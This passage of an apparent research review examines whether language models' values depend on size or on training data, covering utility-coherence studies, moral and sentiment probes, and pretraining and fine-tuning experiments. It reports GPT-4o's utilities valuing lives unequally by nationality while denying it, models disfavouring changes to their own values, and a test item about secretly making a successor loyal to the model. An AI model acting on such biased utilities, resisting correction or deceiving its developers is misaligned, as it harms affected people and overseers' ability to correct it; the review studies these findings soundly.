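Setting the utilities for two countries equal gives an exchange rate between lives. If both countries have $a = 0.5$ and their values of $b$ differ by 1.15, one life in the favoured country is worth $e^{1.15/0.5}$, or about ten, in the other. GPT-4o's utilities value roughly ten American lives the same as one Japanese life, although the model may deny valuing one nationality over another if asked directly. Because utility is logarithmic in the number of lives, each equal step in utility multiplies that number, so the exchange rate looks more dramatic than the difference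 in utility behind it. The rate can't be found from any single answer. It exists only because many of the model's answers are consistent with one another, and if they weren't, it would depend on which questions were asked.

This is the best reason to think that an incoherent small model lacks values rather than having weak ones. If there is no fact about how much it would give up for an outcome, there seems to be no fact about how much it values that outcome. The difference also matters in practice, because a value system might lead a model to oppose revision of its values as a whole, which a set of unrelated biases couldn't do. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models gave lower utility to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed (the correlation between MMLU and willingness to accept such changes was −0.64), though the paper doesn't say that current models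 actively resist changes to their values.

Some later writers describe the change as sudden. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing groups of AI systems, cites these results in a passage that also describes "phase transition behavior" and qualitative changes at "critical scales". If coherence appeared that way, the critical scale would be a natural size threshold. The passage mentions a figure of 22 billion parameters, but for a different ability, correcting morally bad answers when asked.

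### Capability and parameter count

The table's correlations are with MMLU scores, and a model can improve its score without gaining parameters. Mazeika and colleagues ordered 21 models by MMLU score to compare their utilities. Llama 2 13B ranked below Qwen2.5 1.5B, a newer model with less than an eighth of the parameters, and Gemma 2 27B ranked below Qwen2.5 14B. Llama 3.3 70B ranked above Llama 3.1 70B, which is the same size. Calling the horizontal axis "scale" therefore groups size with better data and newer training methods.

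Among the 18 open models in that list, coherence very probably rises with parameter count, because ranking them by parameter count gives nearly the same order as ranking them by MMLU, with a rank correlation of about 0.89. But the larger models were usually also trained with more computing power, and often on more text, so the effect of size can't be isolated in this sample.

MMLU, like the forced choices between outcomes, is a multiple-choice test. A model that is bad at matching its answer to the right letter will do badly on both, so some of the correlation may reflect that skill rather than anything about values. This objection is weaker for the free-form questions but still has some force, because the utilities used to score them come from choices between A and B.

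### A gradual trend

If coherent values required a minimum model size, the data should show a size below which coherence is absent. These results show no such threshold. Mazeika and colleagues describe steady improvement, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #48* similarly summarises the finding as preferences becoming "increasingly structured and predictable". Even the weakest models in the chart of fitted utilities were above chance.

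The cycle rates can also be explained without a sudden change. In the calculation with a fixed ranking, cycles fell from 25% to under 1% as $p$ rose from 0.5 to 0.99, only because there were fewer mistakes. A fall in cycles could therefore mean that an ordering forms as models grow, or that smaller models already had the ordering but gave noisier answers.

One could still set a threshold, such as requiring that a model's utilities predict 90% of its new choices, but it would need a justification other than the data, which show no abrupt change at that point. The threshold can't be perfect coherence, because people aren't perfectly coherent either. The argument that incoherent models lack values is strong for a model that answers at random, but much weaker for one whose utilities predict 70% of its choices, because that model has an exchange rate between outcomes, though with a wide margin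 of error.

The probe results look more like a threshold, since the probes found almost nothing in the smallest model. But the researchers trained these probes to predict utilities fitted to each model's own answers. If a small model's answers are noisy, its fitted utilities are noisy too, so the probe's target is partly random. The probe's failure is good evidence that the small model doesn't clearly encode those particular utilities, but not that it lacks information about which outcomes people consider good or bad. Three models are also too few to locate a threshold anywhere between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters.

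### Convergence and shared training text

As language models get larger, their utilities become more similar. Size alone might not explain this, because models could each have coherent values and still prefer different things. *Utility Engineering* suggests that the main reason is pretraining on overlapping data. Large models learn similar facts from the same web pages, and they may learn similar evaluations there too. If so, greater size could help a model absorb the evaluations in its text more accurately, but the text would determine what they were. Post-training could also explain the similarity, because all the models were chat assistants and companies train their assistants towards much the same behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues didn't test base models separately, so their results can't distinguish the effect of pretraining from that of post-training.

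The correlation of −0.98 for convergence also overstates how regular the trend is. Each point combines a model with the four others closest to it in MMLU score, so neighbouring points share most of their models, which smooths the trend. Some convergence would appear even if every model had the same underlying values, because noisier answers make the utilities of weaker models look more different than they are. The researchers also mention that a difference in utilities can reflect a difference in beliefs. For example, a model that believes cancer has already been cured may put little value on the news that it has been.

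They also ran an experiment that bears on whether a small model can have different or more orderly preferences. They had Llama 3.3 70B play groups of six citizens, with profiles based on US census data, and recorded how the majority of each group voted on pairs of outcomes. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,196 of these questions. On 2,550 others, its agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The training changed the small model's preferences a great deal without adding parameters.

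Eight billion parameters are therefore enough to reproduce most of a simulated assembly's choices, including on pairs that weren't in the training questions. This doesn't refute the claim that coherent values require a large model, because the votes came from a larger model rather than from human text, and an assembly's majority preferences can be circular. The trained model's free-form answers also matched its highest-utility option slightly less often than before training (30.0% against 36.6%). But if small models are less coherent after ordinary training, the experiment makes lack of capacity a less likely explanation.

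### Later studies

*Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of evidence on whether language models have anything like good and bad feelings, describes a follow-up in which Ren and colleagues repeated the method with newer models and different outcomes. They asked models to choose between experiences the models themselves go through, instead of the hypothetical states of the world used in the original study. Coherence again appeared to increase with scale, which gives some assurance that the trend doesn't depend on the original 500 outcomes. They also estimated a zero point for the utilities, so that an experience can be called good or bad rather than only better or worse than another.

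In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) applied the method to GPT-5.1 with 144 classroom scenarios, asking about each of the 10,296 possible pairs ten times. Only 0.22% of the triples he sampled were circular, and the fitted utilities matched 92.79% of the model's preferences. This confirms that a leading model can be very coherent, but a study of one model can't show a trend across models. The scenarios may also have been fairly easy to rank. Autenrieth wrote three for each of 48 educational principles: one that followed the principle, one that was neutral and one that contradicted it. A model that reliably prefers good teaching to bad would avoid many of the possible cycles for that reason alone.

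A coherent ranking might also differ from one setting to another. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same when they translated the questions, added typing errors, changed the option labels or put long software logs before the question. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models' preferences between countries changed with the context in which a company might deploy the models. It also repeated the utility method in several such contexts with 50 of the original outcomes. If a model has a different ranking in each context, each ranking could pass the test of coherence, but calling any one of them the model's values would be misleading.

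Zhou and Ackerman's results fit worst with the view that coherent values require a large model. Their fitted utilities predicted 93.6% of new choices for Qwen3.5 9B and 93.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2, which has many times as many parameters. Accuracy was lowest for both models on the policy questions, at 88.9%. The best of the seven models, Qwen3.6-Plus, reached 95.6%, so greater size could add little. *Incoherent Values?* also reports a stricter test, with graded outcomes, in which scores did not rise steadily with size within the GPT-5.4 family.

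Someone who thinks size is necessary could answer that 9 billion parameters is already large, since the smallest model in the original study had half a billion. That is a fair reply, but it means giving up the idea that only the biggest models have coherent preferences, and it would need evidence from models with fewer than 9 billion parameters trained on equally good text. They could also say that Qwen3.5 9B's consistency may come from distillation from a larger model rather than from human text.

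## The view that small models already learn what people call good and bad

The chat models in *Utility Engineering* had to make thousands of choices that fit a single ranking. Evaluative encoding, the weakest of the five criteria for a preference, is far less demanding, and researchers have found it in much smaller and older systems. On this view, extra parameters mainly refine a distinction between good and bad that models learn early. Most of the evidence dates from before 2025 and doesn't describe current models, but a result from 2017 can still refute the claim that encoding requires a large model.

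### Word vectors

Some of the simplest systems that learn from text are tables of word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers, often 300 of them. An algorithm adjusts the numbers until words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors. "Tea" ends up close to "coffee" because people write similar things about both. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

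In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan used word vectors to imitate a psychological test of people's automatic associations. Their Word Embedding Association Test starts with a set $A$ of pleasant words and a set $B$ of unpleasant ones. It scores any other word $w$ by how much closer it is to the pleasant set:

$$s(w)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

To compare two groups of words, such as flowers $X$ and insects $Y$, the test divides the difference between their average scores by the standard deviation of all the scores. The result is an effect size:

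$$d=\frac{\bar{s}_X-\bar{s}_Y}{\text{sd}(s)}$$

Suppose the flowers average 0.08, the insects average −0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.08. The effect size is then 0.12 divided by 0.08, or 1.5, which is large because the maximum for groups of equal size is 2. Word vectors learn prejudices in the same way. According to *BERT has a Moral Compass* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2019), Caliskan and her coauthors showed that systems trained on human language pick up stereotypes such as the false idea that women are less qualified for prestigious professions.

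Such a table is large. With 300 numbers for each of two million words, it holds 600 million numbers, more than some of the neural networks discussed below. But the test uses only about a hundred of those words, which name flowers and insects or are pleasant or unpleasant. If every other word were deleted, the remaining 30,000 numbers would give exactly the same effect size. The other words matter during training, because the vectors for "rose" and "wasp" depend on the words that appear near them. After training, storing which words people use approvingly takes very little space.

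A table of word vectors meets only the first criterion. It can't combine words, so "kill" has the same vector in "kill time" and "kill people".

### Moral scores for sentences

A sentence encoder produces one vector for a whole sentence, so it can treat killing time and killing people differently. Jentzsch and colleagues (2019) used one to score actions by comparing a question with two opposite answers. If $q$ is the vector for "Should I kill people?", $a$ the vector for "Yes, you should" and $b$ the vector for "No, you should not", the score is

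$$\cos(a,q)-\cos(b,q)$$

A cosine of 0.5 with "yes" and 0.6 with "no" gives killing people a score of −0.1, which counts against it. Jentzsch and colleagues averaged the score over ten question templates, such as "Is it allowed to...?", so that no single phrasing decided the result. The encoder's scores implied that killing time is fine and killing living beings is not.

Schramowski and colleagues repeated this with two encoders and compared the scores for single verbs with those from the word association test. The correlation was 0.73 for the Universal Sentence Encoder and 0.88 for the newer SBERT, the version of BERT trained to compare sentences. They concluded that a better representation of language brings a better representation of moral values. However, the verbs were the most positive and most negative ones the association test had found, and leaving out the middle of a range raises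 a correlation. Both sets of scores also came from computers, so agreement between them doesn't show that either agrees with people. The two encoders differ in design and training, so the improvement isn't evidence about the effect of size.

Schramowski and colleagues later found that scores from the moral direction in BERT-large, which has about 340 million parameters, correlated with people's answers at 0.78 for the students and 0.79 for the 234 people online. The 117 questions covered actions with and without context. The model's scores ran from −1 to 1 and depended on context, with "killing time" at 0.4 and "killing people" at −1. Some scores were badly off. The model gave "eating meat" −0.6, compared with 0.8 from the people online, and "helping old people" only 0.1, compared with their 0.9.

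The researchers found the direction using verbs they had selected as positive, negative or neutral. When they used random verbs instead, the main line of variation correlated at most moderately with people's answers. So BERT's representations of actions do not vary mainly by moral value, and finding the direction required people who already knew which verbs were good and bad. Still, the information must have been in the encoder, because the direction also worked for phrases that had not been used to find it.

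The direction also worked for whole statements. In 966 pairs, such as shooting at a paper target and shooting at a person, the acceptable statement scored higher 84.16% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Schramowski and colleagues call this a preference selection task, but they did the selecting themselves, by taking whichever statement scored higher. They also used the direction to filter GPT-2's output, again with a rule they wrote to reject words. This reduced the share of prompts that led to at least one highly toxic continuation from 9.82% to 1.17%.

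BERT came closer to meeting the second criterion, predicting human evaluations, when it filled in blanks. For "Stealing money is a ___ behaviour", its top answer was "criminal", and for killing time it was "normal". The researchers had removed "common", which usually came first for neutral and positive actions. But for harming strangers, BERT's top three answers were "dangerous", "normal" and "natural", so its predictions were unreliable.

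### Sentiment that changes what a model writes

To show that a model uses an encoding, researchers have to change the encoding and see whether the model's predictions change. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, did this with a network that predicted Amazon product reviews one byte (roughly one letter) at a time. The network was trained on a single pass through over 82 million reviews and had about 82 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

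The network summarised the text so far in 4,096 numbers, called units. One unit tracked sentiment, rising when a review became favourable and falling when it became critical, although the training data did not label reviews as positive or negative. A threshold on this unit classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30% accuracy. A classifier that used all 4,096 units reached 92.88%, so this one unit held nearly all the information the network retained about sentiment.

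When Radford and colleagues fixed the unit at a positive value, the network wrote recommendations for hammocks and trousers. When they fixed it at a negative value, the network wrote about broken products and wasted money, though some of the text still contained praise. The unit therefore affects which evaluations the network predicts, so the network meets the second criterion, at least for products. But product sentiment is very different from moral judgment, since a customer can be delighted with a watch that was stolen.

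The training text made this easier. Knowing whether the reviewer liked the product is one of the most useful things for predicting a review, and Radford and colleagues chose reviews because they wanted to study sentiment. The training text also seems to have limited the result. On Yelp reviews of businesses, increasing the number of labelled examples ten-thousandfold raised accuracy by little more than one percentage point, to 95.22%, slightly below a simple classifier that used common word sequences. Radford and colleagues call this a "capacity ceiling", which suggests that the network was too small, but their first explanation is that product reviews don't discuss things like hospitality and atmosphere, which matter for businesses. A larger network trained on the same reviews would still have lacked that information.

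GPT-2 small learned a similar distinction from web pages of all kinds. It has about 85 million parameters, or about 124 million including its table of token vectors. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) gave it short film reviews containing "I thought this movie was" followed by a positive or negative adjective. They looked for the direction in its internal activity that best separated the two kinds of adjective. Five methods found similar directions, with cosines between 0.73 and 0.99, while a random direction had a cosine of at most 0.02 with any of them. One of the methods only sorted the activity into two clusters, without using labels for which adjectives were positive.

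Tigges and colleagues then checked the directions on ordinary web text. Words at the extreme ends had the expected sentiment 78% to 89% of the time, depending on the method. GPT-4 labelled the words, with only a cursory human check. The encoding also reflects context, unlike word vectors. In "You never fail", the activity for "fail" starts negative and becomes positive in later layers. Across 27 examples of negation, the sentiment flipped 78% to 100% of the time.

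They also swapped parts of GPT-2 small's activity between positive and negative versions of the miniature reviews to see which swaps changed the ending. Nine attention heads, components that move information between words, account for most of the effect. Some carry sentiment from the adjective and verb to the last mention of "movie", and others use it to predict the final word.

They used a larger model, Pythia 1.4B, to measure how much the direction alone controls. Swapping only the activity along a direction trained for this purpose reversed the model's verdict on every miniature review. With a direction found by clustering, the swap reversed 73% of verdicts. On real film reviews, these figures fell to 53.5% and 14.8%, and a random direction almost never changed the verdict. A single direction evidently carries much of the sentiment in simple sentences but less of it in real reviews.

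### Models trained on ten million words

Two of the smallest language models with published scores on moral questions come from BabyLM, a 2023 competition to train models on limited text. For *Mini Minds*, Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin (2023) trained Bebeshka (16 million parameters) and Zlata (66 million) on ten million words, including film subtitles, children's books and speech addressed to children. They tested both models on ETHICS, a set of moral judgement tasks.

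Bebeshka scored 64.6% on justice, 71.4% on deontology (duties and what is permitted), 74.1% on virtue and 69.0% on utilitarianism (which of two scenarios is more pleasant). But before each test, Proskurina and her coauthors trained it on labelled examples of the task. The scores therefore indicate that 16 million parameters are enough to learn moral labels moderately well, but not how much Bebeshka had already learned about morality from the ten million words. One could test this by training an identical network with random parameters on the same labels and comparing the scores.

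Zlata had only 15 worked examples in its prompt. It scored between 49.6% and 53.3% on four of the five tasks, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. It scored 72.0% on virtue, which involves judging whether a character trait fits a described person. That score may not be better than chance either, because a model that always answers "no" will score high if most of the traits don't fit.

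Proskurina and colleagues report that their small models do better than much larger ones on some tasks. They list GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, at 15.2% on justice, 15.9% on deontology and 18.2% on virtue. These can't be ordinary accuracies on two-way questions unless GPT-3 could identify the right answers and systematically gave the wrong ones, since reversing its answers on justice would then give 84.8% accuracy.

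The older scores probably use a stricter measure, such as giving credit for a group of related questions only if the model answers all of them correctly. With groups of four, guessing would score about 6%, and Bebeshka's 64.6% on justice would become about 17%, close to GPT-3's score, if its errors were independent. The small model's apparent lead of 49 percentage points could therefore come almost entirely from the difference in scoring.

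The utilitarianism scores look more comparable, since none is far below 50%. RoBERTa-large, which is about 22 times the size of Bebeshka and was trained on much more text, scored 79.5%, and GPT-3 scored 73.7%. This fits the idea that greater scale refines moral judgement, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of parameter count from that of the amount of training text.

### Loaded words first, context later

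The most recent evidence comes from copies of a single model saved at intervals during pretraining. Ai2, a research institute, published these copies of its OLMo-2 1B model, which has 1.5 billion parameters despite its name. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained probes on 37 copies from the first 36,000 steps (adjustments of the parameters), which covered about 76 billion tokens. All are base models, so post-training can't explain the results.

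The easier test used pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", in which one sentence contains a morally loaded word. Average accuracy across the model's layers was 76% by step 1,000 (about 2 billion tokens, or roughly a thousandth of pretraining) and 96% by the end. But a classifier based only on which words a sentence contains gets 86% on this test, so success requires little more than recognising loaded words.

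In the harder test, the moral difference depends on context. For example, "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother" is paired with a version in which she lies to humiliate him. Average accuracy passed 70% at about step 5,000, although the step ranged from 4,000 to 7,000 depending on how Reblitz-Richardson divided the 200 pairs between training and testing. Accuracy levelled off at 77%, compared with 63% for the classifier that uses only words.

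Training the probe on three kinds of pair and testing it on a fourth was a better test of whether the model had learned something general. In the four kinds, the moral difference depended on the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles of the people involved. After full pretraining, the probes got 84.8% on the kind left out of their training, while the classifier that only sees words got 59.8%. The probes' accuracy on this test rose early, from 55% before pretraining to 78% at step 5,000 and about 82% at step 9,000, where it stayed.

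The comparison with the word classifier probably makes the probe look better than it is. The classifier treats every word as unrelated to every other, so training it on "protect" and "humiliate" doesn't help it with "innocent" and "guilty". Word vectors would already help, since "protect", "safe" and "innocent" are pleasant words while "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" are unpleasant. The probe might therefore be generalizing from how pleasant the words are rather than from whether the whole sentence describes something good. Some pairs count against this explanation. For example, giving bread to a hungry stranger is better than giving it to a wealthy one, although "hungry" is the less pleasant word.

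Three standard controls hold out particular words, paraphrase the sentences or swap in misleading words. Reblitz-Richardson did not run them and argues that the transfer test is stricter. A classifier based on averaged word vectors would be a more informative comparison than any of the three, because it would directly measure how accurately pleasantness alone can classify the sentences.

Reblitz-Richardson has not yet run the context test on a larger model, but the companion paper, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), compares OLMo-2 1B with OLMo-2 7B, which has nearly five times as many parameters. It trains separate probes for six moral concerns: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The cosines between the six probe directions would be close to 1 if a model had only one general detector of moral content, and close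 to 0 if it treated the concerns as unrelated. Across layers, the average cosine ranged from 0.216 to 0.274 in the smaller model and from 0.193 to 0.244 in the larger one. Six non-moral probes, for properties such as tense and topic, had an average cosine of 0.013 in the smaller model.

Both models therefore distinguish the moral concerns while also representing something the concerns share, and the larger model's extra parameters barely changed this. The shared element might be emotion rather than morality, since sentences about cruelty and betrayal are emotional, and Reblitz-Richardson did not control for this. Each probe also learned from only 32 pairs of sentences, and all the models come from the same family.

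The encoding seemed sturdier in the larger model. Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the models' activity and measured how much it took to bring a probe's accuracy below 60%. The average was 5.0 for the smaller model and 10.6 for the larger. Part of this difference may come from the measurement, because the noise levels stopped at 10 for the smaller model and went up to 100 for the larger. The same amount of noise also does less damage when a model's activity is larger, and correcting for this removed most of the differences in other comparisons. When probes trained on short sentences had to classify longer stories, the larger model did no better, with 54.0% accuracy against 61.3% for the smaller model.

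Training text can also affect how fragile the encoding is, even when model size stays the same. Reblitz-Richardson trained three copies of the 1B model from step 1,000, one on fables and fairy tales, one on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on Darwin. Probe accuracy at the best layer ended at 74% or 75% in all three. But the encoding was more fragile in the copy trained on repeated statements than in the one trained on stories, though the difference was only just significant after correcting for the size of the activity.

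None of these probes tested choices. Reblitz-Richardson studied dilemmas, such as a nurse who breaks the rules to relieve a dying patient's pain. The direction for a dilemma overlapped about equally with the directions for the two conflicting concerns, which Reblitz-Richardson interprets as the model representing the conflict before resolving it. However, the probes learned only to distinguish dilemmas from neutral sentences, so they were unlikely to detect a resolution even if the model had one.

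### Size and the criteria these models meet

If size determined how far a model gets through the five criteria, the larger systems should meet stricter ones. They don't:

| System | Parameters | Training text | Highest criterion shown without moral labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bebeshka | 16 million | 10 million words | None |
| Zlata | 66 million | 10 million words | None clearly |
| Review network | About 82 million | 82 million product reviews | Predicting evaluations of products |
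| GPT-2 small | 85 million, or 124 million with its token table | Web pages | Predicting evaluations in simple film reviews |
| BERT-large | About 340 million | Books and Wikipedia | Predicting evaluations, unreliably |
| Word vectors | Around 600 million for a large table | Varies | Encoding |
| OLMo-2 1B | 1.5 billion | 2.2 trillion tokens | Encoding |

The largest model in the table meets a weaker criterion than the review network because researchers only probed it, whereas they changed the review network's sentiment unit and observed what it wrote. OLMo-2 1B would very likely pass a test of predicting evaluations if given one. Nobody probed the two BabyLM models before teaching them the answers, so their blank results don't show that they encode nothing.

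*Utility Engineering* used probes to look for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's own fitted utilities and found almost no trace of them. Reblitz-Richardson instead probed a model of similar size for distinctions that people make, and found them. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a small model can contain information about good and bad even if its choices are too noisy to reveal a clear ranking.

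A supporter of the size claim can accept these results and reply that values begin with coherent choices, which none of these experiments tested. That reply is consistent, but it narrows the claim. If models with about 80 million parameters already use what people call good and bad to predict text, a minimum size for having values would have to be the size at which a model starts to choose consistently based on that difference, not the size at which it first learns the difference.

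## The view that training text and training stage decide the values

Supporters of this view think that training decides a model's values, so its parameter count is a poor predictor of them. A model that can tell good from bad may still choose either, and two models of the same size may choose differently. To find out why, researchers have kept size fixed, or nearly so, and changed either the training text or the later stages of training.

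### Changing the pretraining text

Tice and colleagues trained four models from scratch to test whether a model trained on text about AI systems deceiving people learns to behave that way itself. All four had the same design, with 6.9 billion parameters, and were trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers used a list of terms to remove most discussion of AI, including evil robots from fiction, and replaced the removed text, about 9% of the total, with repeats of other documents. The other two were trained on the ordinary web text plus documents written by language models, which made up about 1% of the total. For one model, these documents showed AI systems misbehaving, and for the other they showed AI systems behaving well, often after considering misbehaving.

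The researchers then asked 4,174 questions, each with an aligned answer and a misaligned one. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The researchers told the model in each prompt that it was an AI assistant, varied the wording, and swapped the order of the answers. They had written the extra documents to match 2,671 of the questions and held out the other 1,503 to test whether any effect carried over to new situations.

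| Pretraining text | Misaligned answers, matched questions | Misaligned answers, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Parameter count can't explain the fall in misaligned answers from 45% to 9%, because it was the same in all four models. The model didn't just memorise the right answers either, since its misaligned answers fell about as steeply on the held-back questions. But the effect was fairly narrow, as the four models hardly differed on questions about general personality traits such as extraversion.

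Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, because each took about 20,000 hours of processor time. Nobody knows how much two runs of the same setup would have differed. A fall of 36 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise from 45% to 51% could be, especially as the held-back questions showed no rise.

Language models wrote the added documents for situations like those in the test, so the fall to 9% is weak evidence about human writing. The filtered model provides better evidence, because the researchers only removed text. Tice and colleagues conclude that existing discussion of AI makes models behave worse. But 45% is close to what a model would score by guessing, so the model trained on ordinary text leaned only slightly. The model that had read very little about AI leaned clearly towards good behaviour. It may have learned this from what people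 write about honesty between humans, or the aligned answers may simply have sounded more acceptable.

### Differences that survive later training

Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They then repeated the matched questions with a prompt telling the models to be helpful, harmless and honest. The pretraining text still affected the answers. The model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AI gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

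The test concerned deception and the pursuit of power by the AI itself, but the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned users asking for toxic or dangerous material. Little in the post-training therefore countered what the models had learned about deception and power, and that learning might not have survived more relevant post-training.

The effect didn't depend on adding the documents early, either. A model trained on them only in the last 1% of pretraining, with about a tenth as much synthetic text, gave misaligned answers 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on them throughout.

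Differences between base models can also survive when developers train them on identical human preferences. A reward model is a language model trained to score answers in place of human judges during post-training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Some answers, such as "freedom" and "success", concerned agency, the pursuit of individual goals. Others, such as "love" and "family", concerned communion, or relationships with other people.

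Reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than those built on Google's Gemma did. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever, as it should if the scores reflect what the models favour. The difference is only relative, because the ten highest-scoring answers from Llama-based models still included more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

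The ten public models differed in size and training data, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same human comparisons and training settings for both. The gap between the two narrowed only during the first third of training. In other runs, it largely disappeared once the models had learned from about 100,000 comparisons. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B still differed from the other two even with that much data.

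The preference data and settings were the same, but the starting models differed slightly in size, and each had already gone through its own company's post-training. To check whether that post-training had caused the gap, Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that the two base models gave to the same words, and found the same split. This traces the difference to pretraining but doesn't prove that the text was responsible, since Llama and Gemma also differ in design.

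They then compared post-trained Llama models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and Gemma models with 2 billion to 27 billion. If $p$ is the probability that a Gemma model gives a word and $q$ is the probability that a Llama model gives it, the word's score is

$$\frac{p+q}{2}\,(\log q-\log p)$$

A positive score means Llama gives the word a higher probability than Gemma does. The first part of the formula stops words that both models are very unlikely to produce from dominating the results. If Gemma gives "freedom" a probability of 10% and Llama gives it 40%, the score is 0.25 × 1.39, or about 0.35.

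In all 21 pairings, "freedom" scored higher than "love". The smallest Llama therefore differed from every Gemma model in the same direction as the largest Llama did, so the direction depended on the family rather than the size. The gap between the two words generally widened as the models grew. This fits the claim that size strengthens values, but the gap can also widen if larger models put more of their probability on a single top-ranked word, even though their ranking of the words stays the same.

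### How fine-tuning changes a model's stances

Bhatia and colleagues seem to conclude the opposite. They argue that supervised fine-tuning, the post-training stage that uses example answers, sets a model's values. They found that the next stage, preference optimisation on pairs of answers, rarely changed those values much.

The researchers started with four base models, Llama 3 with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 billion and 8 billion. At intervals during training, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and the death penalty, and collected five answers to each. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic, and the researchers averaged these estimates to get the model's value on that topic. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

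This kind of stance is closer to a stated preference than a revealed one, because a model can generate arguments for more immigration without giving anything up. But the measure does allow direct comparison of training sets.

The researchers fine-tuned copies of each model on two popular collections. WildChat contains real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and 72.3% of the relevant ones in their sample were neutral. Alpaca contains instructions and answers generated by an older OpenAI model, and 67% of its relevant examples were supportive. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat raised its neutrality about immigration by 38 percentage points. Training the same base model on Alpaca raised its neutrality by only 1 point, but its support by 15.

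The change happened quickly. With WildChat, the model had nearly reached its most neutral point after 9% of the training steps. The researchers saved their first copy of the model around then, so the shift may have been even faster.

Some of this was a change in how the models responded rather than in their opinions. In a sample of WildChat's neutral conversations, 62% were closer to refusals than to balanced answers, so a model could become "neutral" by learning to decline the question. OpenAI's models wrote the answers in both collections, so even where fine-tuning did set a stance, the model had learned it from another model's answers, not directly from people.

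Bhatia and colleagues describe preference optimisation on two standard datasets as causing "minimal to no value drift", though some of the changes they measured were larger than that. SimPO, one of the three algorithms they tested, raised support for action on climate change by 27 points, more than the 15-point rise that Alpaca produced on immigration. Most changes were smaller, and the researchers have a good explanation. The preferred and rejected answers in the standard datasets usually take similar stances and differ in style, so they contain little information about which stance to take.

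To test this explanation, they had a larger Qwen model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They trained some models to prefer the supportive answers and others to prefer the opposing ones. Using DPO, a method that directly raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, they increased the 3-billion-parameter Llama's support for abortion by 84 points in one run and its opposition by 90 points in the other. Two copies of the same model, with the same number of parameters, ended up with opposite stances, which is strong evidence against size as the explanation for what a model favours.

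A third algorithm, PPO, hardly changed the same Llama model's values, probably because it penalises a model for moving too far from its starting point. But after fine-tuning on Alpaca, PPO increased opposition to progressive economic policies by 54 points. (The paper reports identical shifts for the Llama and Qwen models trained on Alpaca, so one set is probably a copying error.) A later stage can therefore change the values a model learned in the first stage if its examples favour one side, but the examples in widely used datasets mostly don't.

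These results provide little evidence about whether size affects the process. The researchers report the same general pattern across their models but give detailed figures only for the 3-billion- and 4-billion-parameter versions. Even the full range, from 3 billion to 8 billion, is too narrow to show how a very small or very large model would respond.

### Encoded and expressed values

Distinguishing encoded values from expressed ones resolves much of the apparent conflict between the claim that pretraining supplies a model's values and the claim that fine-tuning sets them. Encoded values are the evaluative distinctions and leanings in a model's internal activity, while expressed values are those that appear in its answers and choices.

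A fine-tuned model may be drawing on distinctions that it learned in pretraining, much as a newspaper reporter draws on what she already knows when she follows her editor's instructions. She may know the usual arguments about immigration and have a firm opinion, yet write neutral articles because her editor requires it. Those instructions can quickly change what she writes, but she needed years to learn the arguments. Bhatia and colleagues didn't vary the pretraining and left its contribution to future work. Their experiments show how fine-tuning changes what a given base model expresses, but pretraining could still have supplied most of what the model encodes.

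Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for moral distinctions in seven base models and their post-trained versions, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They studied the moral concerns of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. As Cho and colleagues did, they found a direction for each concern by subtracting averages, using about 200 short scenarios per concern and contrasting scenarios, such as breaches of social convention. They tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern.

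All seven base models distinguished all five concerns, so post-training wasn't needed to create these distinctions. But some of the distinctions were weak. The researchers report only that every direction ranked a relevant post above an irrelevant one more than 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They also used the layer that gave the clearest separation for each concern, which makes the results look somewhat better than if they had chosen the layer in advance. Testing the same directions in an untrained network would help show how much of the separation came from pretraining.

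Post-training affected the distinctions differently across models. It made care much easier to distinguish in Llama 3.1 8B, weakened all five distinctions in Qwen2.5 7B, and changed little in Llama 3.1 70B.

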